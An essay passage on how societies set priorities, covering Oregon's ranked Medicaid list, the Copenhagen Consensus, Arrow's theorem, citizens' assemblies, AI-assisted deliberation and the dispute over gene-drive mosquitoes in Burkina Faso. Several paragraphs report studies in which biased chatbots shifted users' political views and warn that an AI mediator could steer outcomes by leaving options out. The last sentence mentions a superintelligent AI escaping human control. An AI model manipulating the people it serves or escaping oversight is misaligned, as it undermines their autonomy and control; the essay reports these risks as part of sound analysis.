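For Oregon's second list, from 1991, the commission first sorted treatments into 17 broad categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that barely improve quality of life last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments mainly by net benefit, then moved some "by hand" where the order still looked wrong. The legislature agreed to fund 587 of the list's 709 lines.

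The commission based the order of the categories on values that people expressed at 47 community meetings, including prevention, quality of life and fairness. More than 1,000 people attended, but Haas and Hall report in *The Oregon Plan*, an Australian review, that 56% of them worked in health care and fewer than 10% had incomes below the poverty level. The people whose care the list would limit had little part in setting those limits, while most Oregonians had private insurance that the list didn't affect.

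Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in August 1992 the government refused permission under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In a letter that Terdal also reproduces, the health department objected that people without a disability consistently rate life with a disability as worse than disabled people do. The telephone survey had brought that bias into the ranking. Oregon's own analysis showed that replacing the survey's ratings with a constant would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places.

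A more accurate survey would have reduced the bias but left a dilemma. Suppose people rate life in a wheelchair at 0.7. Saving a wheelchair user who will live another 40 years then counts as 28 QALYs, while saving a person in full health who will live just as long counts as 40. Rating every life at 1 removes that inequality, but then a treatment that lets someone walk again adds no QALYs.

Oregon dropped the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, say that federal lawyers would accept only two objective factors: whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. As a result, the commissioners had to rely more on their own judgment. The government approved the revised plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*.

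Cost still matters very little in the ranking, because the commission uses it only to break ties. Since a revision in 2006, the commission has calculated each score by multiplying a weight for the category by points for health, suffering, effectiveness and other factors. In the examples in the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology*, schizophrenia scores 3,600 and a minor sprain scores 2.

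The list helped Oregon justify covering more people, but it saved less than its designers had hoped. DiPrete and Coffman report that the funded lines cost about 90% as much as the whole list, because much of the expensive care ranks high. The federal government also limited how far Oregon could cut benefits when money ran short. In 2003 the state instead raised premiums for some of the poorest members, and Perry and Hotze report that enrolment in that part of the programme fell from 104,000 to 49,000.

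From 1 January 2027, Oregon may no longer refuse to cover a treatment because it ranks below the funding line, according to a February letter from the Oregon Health Authority (2026) to legislators. Wilson's (2026) draft plan, *Notice of Intent*, would keep the ranked list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary. Wilson estimates that covering the extra treatments will raise the rates Oregon pays its health plans by only 0.7%.

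### Fifty billion dollars in Copenhagen

The Copenhagen Consensus compared much more varied problems. In May 2004 the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg asked eight leading economists how the world should spend an extra $50 billion. They considered ten challenges, from civil war to water supply. Specialists wrote a paper on each challenge, and other specialists criticised it.

According to the organisers' press release, Copenhagen Consensus (2004), the panel discussed 38 proposals and ranked the 17 that had enough evidence behind them. It recommended $27 billion for HIV/AIDS, $12 billion for malnutrition and $13 billion for malaria, a total slightly over the budget. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Outcome* explains that free trade came third because it would cost little and could bring benefits of up to $2,400 billion a year. The panel ranked the three climate proposals (two carbon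 taxes and the Kyoto Protocol) last and labelled them "Bad".

The result for climate depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, used about 1.5% and found that all three proposals were worth their cost. Critics on the project thought that rate too low. If a measure costs $1 now and prevents $10 of damage in 100 years, that benefit is worth $2.26 today at 1.5% but less than eight cents at 5%, so the measure is worth its cost only at the lower rate. A malaria programme that pays off within ten years is worth its cost at either rate.

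The discount rate depends partly on how rich we expect future people to be. If people in 2100 will be much richer than we are, an extra dollar will matter less to them, and growth driven by AI would strengthen this reason for discounting. The rate also depends on an ethical judgment, which better data can't settle, about whether a benefit counts for less just because it comes later.

The fixed budget also shaped the result. It makes sense to spend a fixed sum on the projects with the highest ratio of benefits to costs, but the Minneapolis Fed's *Giving Aid Effectively* points out that this leaves some worthwhile projects with nothing. A larger budget might fund both malaria nets and clean energy. A carbon tax also fits poorly into a question about how to spend a fixed sum, because it raises money for governments and need not use up an aid budget. And someone who thinks rich countries must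 stop harming others through their emissions would not treat climate policy as a form of charity to be ranked against others.

Several critics objected to the choice of experts and proposals. The economist Jeffrey Sachs argued in Nature that the budget was too small and that the panel needed specialists from other fields. Oliver described Lomborg in a news report at the time as an outspoken critic of the Kyoto Protocol, which made environmentalists suspicious. The Economist, which co-sponsored the project, noted that journalists kept asking why the challenges included nothing on the role of women. Robert Mendelsohn, an economist who reviewed the climate paper, thought its proposals were so extreme that the panel could only reject them. Thomas Schelling, a panel member, later said he would have ranked a more modest climate proposal higher.

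Lomborg (2005), in *$50 billion*, replied that resources are limited and that we are morally obliged to do the most good we can with every pound. Refusing to rank problems doesn't avoid the choice, because governments already spend more on some than on others. This is a strong defence of making priorities explicit, but a weaker one of any particular ranking, since people can reasonably choose different discount rates.

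Later rounds support both sides. In 2008 HIV/AIDS fell from first place because the world had made progress on it, as Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* reports, and vitamins and minerals for malnourished children came first. A ranking should change this way when a problem becomes less neglected. The 2008 panel put research into low-carbon energy in the middle of its list of 30 proposals but still ranked emission cuts alone last. Climate change was the same problem as before, so its position clearly depended on the remedy proposed. The question for the 2012 round was where to start with $75 billion, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus III*.

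### A vote that goes in a circle

If calculation can't decide between values, perhaps people should vote. Suppose a former mining town with high cancer rates, a port that floods, and a young suburb with crowded schools must choose one problem for a shared AI research programme. All three have read the same excellent analysis and accept its forecasts.

| Community | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
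|---|---|---|---|
| Mining town | Cancer | Clean energy | Schooling |
| Port | Clean energy | Schooling | Cancer |
| Suburb | Schooling | Cancer | Clean energy |

Cancer beats clean energy by two votes to one, clean energy beats schooling by two to one, and schooling beats cancer by two to one. So whichever problem they choose, a majority would prefer another.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, because the option added last always wins. If the communities first choose between cancer and clean energy, cancer wins and then loses to schooling. If they start with schooling and cancer, schooling wins and then loses to clean energy.

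In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all these conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people hold, and never produces a circle.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
3. The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
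4. No single person's ranking always becomes the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Giving points for each place avoids circular rankings but fails the third condition. Suppose three towns rank cancer first, clean energy second and schooling last, while two towns rank clean energy first, schooling second and cancer last. With two points for first place and one for second, clean energy beats cancer by 7 to 6. If the towns drop schooling from the list and give one point for first place, cancer wins by 3 to 2, though no town has changed its order of preference. The choice of problems on the list can therefore change the winner, as it may have done in Copenhagen.

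Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids it by also measuring how much each person gains, but someone then has to put different people's gains on the same scale. Oregon did this with a telephone survey, and the federal government objected to this. Even an AI that predicted every gain perfectly would have no neutral way to choose the scale.

Circles may not be common in practice. If three voters each rank three options at random, a circle appears in one of 18 cases on average. If everyone's views fall along a single line, such as how much to spend in total, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a circle. The political theorist Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion can bring people's views closer to a single line, especially on issues they had not thought about much. This helps if people agree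 on what they are arguing about, even if they still disagree on the answer.

### Fair ways to disagree

Norman Daniels, a philosopher who had questioned the justice of Oregon's plan, developed a different approach with the psychiatrist James Sabin in the late 1990s. They accepted that people would go on disagreeing about health priorities and asked what would make a decision legitimate to those who lose. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

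| Condition | What it requires | Oregon | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Decisions and reasons are public | Mostly met | Mostly met |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people accept the reasons as relevant | Disputed over disability | Disputed over discounting |
| Appeal | People can challenge decisions, and new evidence can change them | Patient appeals and regular reviews | Later rounds, but no right of appeal |
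| Enforcement | Someone makes sure the other conditions hold | State and federal law | None |

Copenhagen's panel only gave advice, so it needed enforcement less than Oregon did. The scheme is weakest on relevance, because people who disagree about values may also disagree about who counts as fair-minded. A fair procedure can also reach a bad decision, but it gives the losers an explanation and a chance to reverse the result, which a formula alone does not. It also suits decisions about AI better than Weinberg's criteria alone, which cover what to consider but not who may object.

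Citizens' assemblies address the problem of who attends by choosing members at random, usually to match the population by age, sex and region. Members get time to question experts. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 two thirds of voters agreed. A similar assembly in Oregon would have included far more poor people. But organisers choose the experts and the question, and governments can ignore the advice.

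Sometimes people can fund several problems instead of choosing one. If the three communities have $90 million, they can spend $30 million on each problem. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its money among several views of what matters, and calls this version of the approach "worldview diversification". Dividing the money works well when the first dollars spent on each problem do the most good. It works badly when a project has a minimum size, because $30 million can't build an $80 million cancer centre that has no other funding. Computing power is easy to divide between research teams, but two teams can't share an instrument at the same moment.

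### AI as a mediator

AI may be more useful for helping people find an acceptable compromise than for calculating the right answer. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in Science in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. The AI drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the AI revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

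Arrow's theorem still applies to the step that combines the rankings, but the AI can add options that weren't on the original ballot. For the three communities, it might propose a programme that starts with schooling and guarantees cancer research the next two years of funding. There may be a compromise that all three prefer to another year of argument, even when votes on the original options form a cycle in which each option loses to another.

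Researchers have since tried similar methods outside the laboratory. In 2025 Andrew Konya and colleagues reported on a process with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, held during the war in Gaza. Language models helped turn their contributions into joint statements, and the final set won at least 84% agreement on each side. This is impressive given the circumstances, but the participants already worked for peace. The study also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

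A much larger exercise took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them, and Google's AI tools sorted and summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas won at least 80% support. But residents judged each idea separately, without a budget, so the results don't show whether they agreed on which ideas to pay for first.

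The same tools could steer people. A mediator that writes the options has much the same power as the person who sets the order of the votes. In a 2025 paper on a related danger, Jillian Fisher and colleagues asked 299 Americans to discuss political topics with a chatbot or to act as a mayor dividing a city budget with its help. Some of the chatbots had a liberal or conservative bias, and people who used them moved towards the chatbot's position, even when it opposed their own party's. Later that year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

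An AI mediator may have this effect without arguing for anything, simply by leaving an unwelcome option out of its summary. Publishing its instructions, as the publicity condition requires, would help, but a model can have a bias that doesn't appear in them. A city could also give the same opinions to mediators from different companies and compare the drafts. If one draft puts cancer first and another puts schooling first, residents should see both before they vote.

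## Gene-drive mosquitoes: agreement on the problem, conflict over the cure

Oregon and the Copenhagen panel ranked problems against one another. Nearly everyone agrees that malaria is a problem, but people still fight over gene-drive mosquitoes, one of the possible cures. The disease killed about 634,000 people in 2025, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement carried by allAfrica (2026). Of these, 464,000 were children under five, or one child every 68 seconds.

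Existing methods have saved millions of lives, but mosquitoes in 49 countries resist at least one insecticide, and the $3.55 billion available for malaria control in 2025 met only 38% of the need. A gene drive could in principle keep working without a new budget every year because the mosquitoes would spread it themselves, but opponents object to it because it spreads this way.

### How a drive spreads

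A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes one of them, at random, to each of its young. A new gene that neither helps nor harms the insect therefore stays about as rare as it was at the start. A gene drive gets round this with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists build into the mosquito's own DNA. In a mosquito that inherits the drive from one parent:

1. CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, in the cells that will produce eggs or sperm.
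2. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which copies the drive across.
3. Nearly all the eggs or sperm then carry the drive, instead of half.

If copying never fails and the drive does its carriers no harm, a parent can pass on a drive-free gene only when both its own copies are drive-free. With random mating, this gives a simple rule:

drive-free share in the next generation = (drive-free share now)²

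The table starts with a new gene that makes up 1% of the copies in the population.

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gene drive | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% | 99% |

Real drives are less reliable. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) says more than 90% of offspring inherit the trait. At exactly 90%, the drive would take 12 generations to reach 99%, which could still be little more than a year. Spreading across a country would take longer, because mosquitoes that live far apart rarely mate.

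A drive can spread even if it harms the species. One type disrupts a gene that females need to breed. Females with one copy of the drive stay fertile, so the drive becomes common before it makes many of them sterile. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that this type wiped out caged populations in eight to 12 generations in a small laboratory study. Another type leaves the mosquitoes alive but stops them from transmitting malaria. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* describes a strain made in Tanzania that carries malaria-blocking traits and could be used with a drive. So far scientists have tested the strain only under containment.

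South Africa is preparing a method that is much easier to stop than a gene drive. Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?* (2026) describes how scientists there breed and sterilise male mosquitoes. Wild females mate only once, so those that mate with a sterile male produce no viable eggs. Nothing passes to the next generation, so a government can end the programme by stopping the releases.

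### Burkina Faso's permits and its ban

Target Malaria, a research consortium, has worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 through a national health research institute. West Africa Weekly's *Burkina Faso Bans Gates-Backed GM Mosquito Experiments, Samples To Be Destroyed Nationwide* lists the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy among its funders. The consortium planned to release modified mosquitoes without a gene drive first, so that scientists, regulators and villagers could gain experience before anyone decided whether to use one.

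The institute's team made Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes on 1 July 2019, according to *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The insects were sterile males, released in the village of Bana. The team later found that they survived less well and moved less than their unmodified male siblings.

Nobody in a village can opt out of a mosquito release, so the project sought agreement from whole communities. This was difficult because residents had no word for "gene", as Scientific American's *A Revolutionary Genetic Experiment is Planned for a West African Village* reported. Moloo (2018) doubted that the villages had given anything close to free, prior and informed consent, despite the project's videos of local supporters. Moloo also objected that Target Malaria employees had joined the official negotiating teams of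 at least two African countries.

The second release, in 2025, had more formal approvals and lasted only days before the government intervened. Target Malaria gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The national biosafety agency authorises the release |
| 15 July | The environmental agency gives a favourable opinion |
| 11 August | The team releases modified males in the village of Souroukoudingan |
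| 18 August | The authorities order the team to suspend all its work |
| 22 August | The research ministry ends the project nationwide |

An ethics committee and the villages had also agreed. The team released about 16,000 mosquitoes, and police raided the institute a week later, according to an opinion article in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer. These mosquitoes had no gene drive either. Scientists had altered the males to father mostly sons, which don't bite.

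The official statement gave no clear reason for the ban, according to Patinvoh's *Burkina* (2025). AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes it as one of several moves by the country's military rulers against non-governmental organisations. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that a local coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. T-Invariant's investigation *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) attributes the ban to a disinformation campaign coordinated from Russia, along with anti-Western feeling and local activists. All of these may have contributed, but nobody outside the government knows which mattered most.

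The government is still fighting malaria. *Lutte contre le paludisme* (Kambou, 2026) describes a national campaign that began in August 2026 to destroy breeding sites, clear drains and inform households. Reported malaria deaths had already fallen from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). But official counts miss people who die without reaching a clinic, and the country still reported about 7.3 million cases.

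### No common African position

An African Union expert panel recommended in 2018 that member states support gene-drive research, and the Union's development agency has published guidance on assessing the risks of modified mosquitoes. Neither step commits any country to a release. As of 2026, no one has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa.

Governments have taken different positions on the research. Uganda allows Target Malaria to work with mosquitoes that have no drive, but no releases are planned. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, reports that Burkina Faso's ban disrupted Ugandan scientists' plans. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives in partnership with a University of California group. Djibouti has gone furthest with another kind of modified mosquito. In 2024 it began releasing males with a gene that kills their female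 offspring and dies out after several generations, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces a trial there.

In Tanzania, much of the public support has come from scientists. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that speakers at a national medical research conference in June called the technology promising, though their support falls well short of a government permit.

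International rules also leave most of the decision to individual countries. In 2018 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to consider releasing gene drives only after case-by-case risk assessments and, "where appropriate", with the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. They adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and the risks of modified organisms in October 2026, according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

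The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose more than 1,500 members include governments, charities and Indigenous peoples' organisations, came close to opposing such releases altogether. Its members adopted a policy on synthetic biology on 14 October 2025 and narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species the next day, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Revive & Restore, which welcomed both results, reports in *Innovation wins* (2025) that 88% voted for the policy. Beyond GM, which supported the moratorium, reports in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that the moratorium lost by a single vote.

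One IUCN draft, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), asked members not to consider releasing organisms that could reproduce and spread in nature, and specifically named gene drives. IUCN's policy calls for a decision on each case and, in its own words, neither supports nor opposes the technology. Neither the vote on the moratorium nor the vote on the policy binds any government, but a moratorium would have given opponents in every country a respected body to cite.

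### Lives, ecosystems and sovereignty

Supporters point first to malaria deaths. If gene drives could eventually prevent a fifth of them, each year of delay would mean about 127,000 more deaths at the 2025 toll. In The Star's *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say* (2025), an expert argues that existing tools are starting to fail, though the article also reports calls for phased releases and strong safeguards. Burkina Faso's ban probably did much less harm than delaying a working gene drive by a year would, because the team was still testing mosquitoes without a drive and nobody knows whether one would work in the wild.

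Ecologists worry that another mosquito species might take over after a release, or that the drive might stop working once some insects become resistant. In a 2019 review, Tilly Collins and colleagues found no predator that depends heavily on the main African malaria mosquito, which makes a collapse of the food web unlikely. But cage experiments can't reproduce a whole ecosystem, and testing a drive in the wild may be irreversible. The moratorium's sponsors stressed this lack of "retrievability" in an explanation published by IUCN.

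More evidence would narrow this dispute without ending it, because the disagreement is partly about values. Someone who thinks people should never redesign a wild species could accept every estimate of lives saved and still object, while a parent who has lost a child to malaria could want the release even if every ecological doubt were sound. Beyond GM reports that more than 100 scientists signed an open letter on each side before the IUCN vote. The IUCN French Committee's *Support for motion 133* (2025), written by an ethics group, argued that a moratorium would keep the IUCN true to its founding values and its responsibility to future generations.

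Sovereignty raises the separate question of who should decide. Burkina Faso's government can reasonably insist that no foreign-funded project may alter the country's wildlife without its approval. But its own agencies had approved the release, and its military rulers took power in a coup in 2022. When they stopped the project, they also overruled the villages that had agreed to it.

Distrust of foreign funders is partly a factual judgment, and history gives some grounds for it. Between the 1920s and 1950s, French colonial doctors in central Africa forced millions of people to be examined and injected for sleeping sickness, and some of the injections had serious side effects. The economists Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero found in 2021 that people in areas that had more of these campaigns are still less willing to accept a free blood test. False rumours about mosquitoes spread more easily where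 people have such reasons to believe them.

Think Global Health therefore recommends that gene drives be evaluated independently of their developers. Developers would supply the mosquitoes and safety data, while independent African-led groups would run the trials under national authorities. This would answer the objection that a project helps write the rules for its own product, but it wouldn't satisfy people who reject gene drives on principle.

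### Mosquitoes cross borders, but consent does not

Burkina Faso has six neighbours, and in one of them, Mali, researchers have caught malaria mosquitoes flying high above the ground, where the wind could carry them up to 300 kilometres in a night. Using a computer model, Ace North and colleagues found in 2019 that releasing gene-drive mosquitoes in a small fraction of Burkina Faso's settlements could greatly reduce mosquito numbers across the whole country. Most of the people affected would live in places where nobody had released mosquitoes or asked for permission.

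A village or country that refuses a gene drive may still get it from a neighbour, whereas a town in Ohio can keep out a data centre by refusing it. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on modified organisms with 173 member states plus the European Union, requires a government to notify and consult neighbouring countries if a release might cross the border and harm them, but it doesn't give them a clear veto.

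The chance of a release depends heavily on how many countries must consent. Suppose Burkina Faso and its six neighbours each have an independent 80% chance of approving a drive. If all seven must agree, the chance of a release is only 21%. If any one of them can act alone, the chance is 79% even when each has only a 20% chance of approving. Requiring unanimous consent can therefore block a cure that most of the countries want, but if each country can decide alone, one of them can impose a risk that most reject.

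Regional decisions may avoid both extremes. Robinson and Wamajji's *Critical conversations on genetic control strategies for malaria control in East Africa* describes a meeting in Dar es Salaam where officials and scientists from the seven members of the East African Community discussed modified mosquitoes. A region could agree in advance on a voting rule, a compensation fund and conditions for stopping a trial. It would still have to decide how much weight to give a country with few malaria deaths relative to one with many. Voting cycles could also make the choice of method unstable. Even a fair procedure would leave some people living with an outcome they had voted against.

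### When cures arrive faster than consent

Faster invention would bring more technologies to this stage. But if a new mosquito takes five years of laboratory work and then ten years of field trials and public consultation, doing the laboratory work ten times faster saves only four and a half of the 15 years. If AI also helped ten teams reach this stage at once, the same villages and regulators would face ten requests instead of one.

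AI could speed up some of the consultation by translating explanations into local languages or simulating what a release would do around a particular village. But people also need time to talk to neighbours they trust and watch how an earlier trial turns out. If the developer supplies a very persuasive AI, the villagers' agreement becomes weaker evidence that they want the release.

A better use of AI may be to design cures that need less consent. In 2019 Charleston Noble and colleagues described a "daisy-chain" drive, in which each part needs the next one to spread. The last part has nothing to drive it, so it gradually disappears, and the others follow. Such a drive would need larger releases and might cost more, but it would be much less likely to spread across a continent. A country could try it with less risk to its neighbours, which would make agreement easier without anyone having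 to change their values.

### What countries want from AI

Countries also differ over AI itself. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about it, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. A majority of US adults now think AI is developing too fast.

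These averages need some care because Ipsos surveys people online, and in countries such as China and India its respondents are wealthier, better educated and more urban than the population as a whole. The regional pattern also depends on the question. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of Brazilians said they were more concerned than excited about AI, roughly the same as in the United States, compared with only 16% of South Koreans.

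Some of the differences probably come from circumstances more than values. Germany has about 45 doctors for every 10,000 people, while Burkina Faso has one or two. A German and a Burkinabè parent who care equally about their children's health could reasonably disagree about an AI medical adviser, because it might replace a doctor in Germany but be the only advice available in Burkina Faso. Trust in government matters too. Pew found that 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI well, compared with 22% of Greeks. A Greek who expected better regulation might want the same things from AI as an Indian.

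Europe had no locally acquired malaria cases in 2015, so a European who opposes gene drives doesn't risk losing a child to malaria by waiting. If that person would support a release after moving to Burkina Faso, the disagreement came from circumstances, and if they would still oppose it, the disagreement came from values. Surveys could separate the two more directly by comparing people in different countries who have similar incomes, jobs and access to doctors, which national averages don't do.

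When the differences come from circumstances, countries can often make different choices without conflict. Burkina Faso could use AI medical advisers widely while Germany used them only alongside doctors. This doesn't work for a technology whose effects cross borders. If one country builds a superintelligent AI that might escape human control, it also imposes that risk on people in countries that would have refused it.
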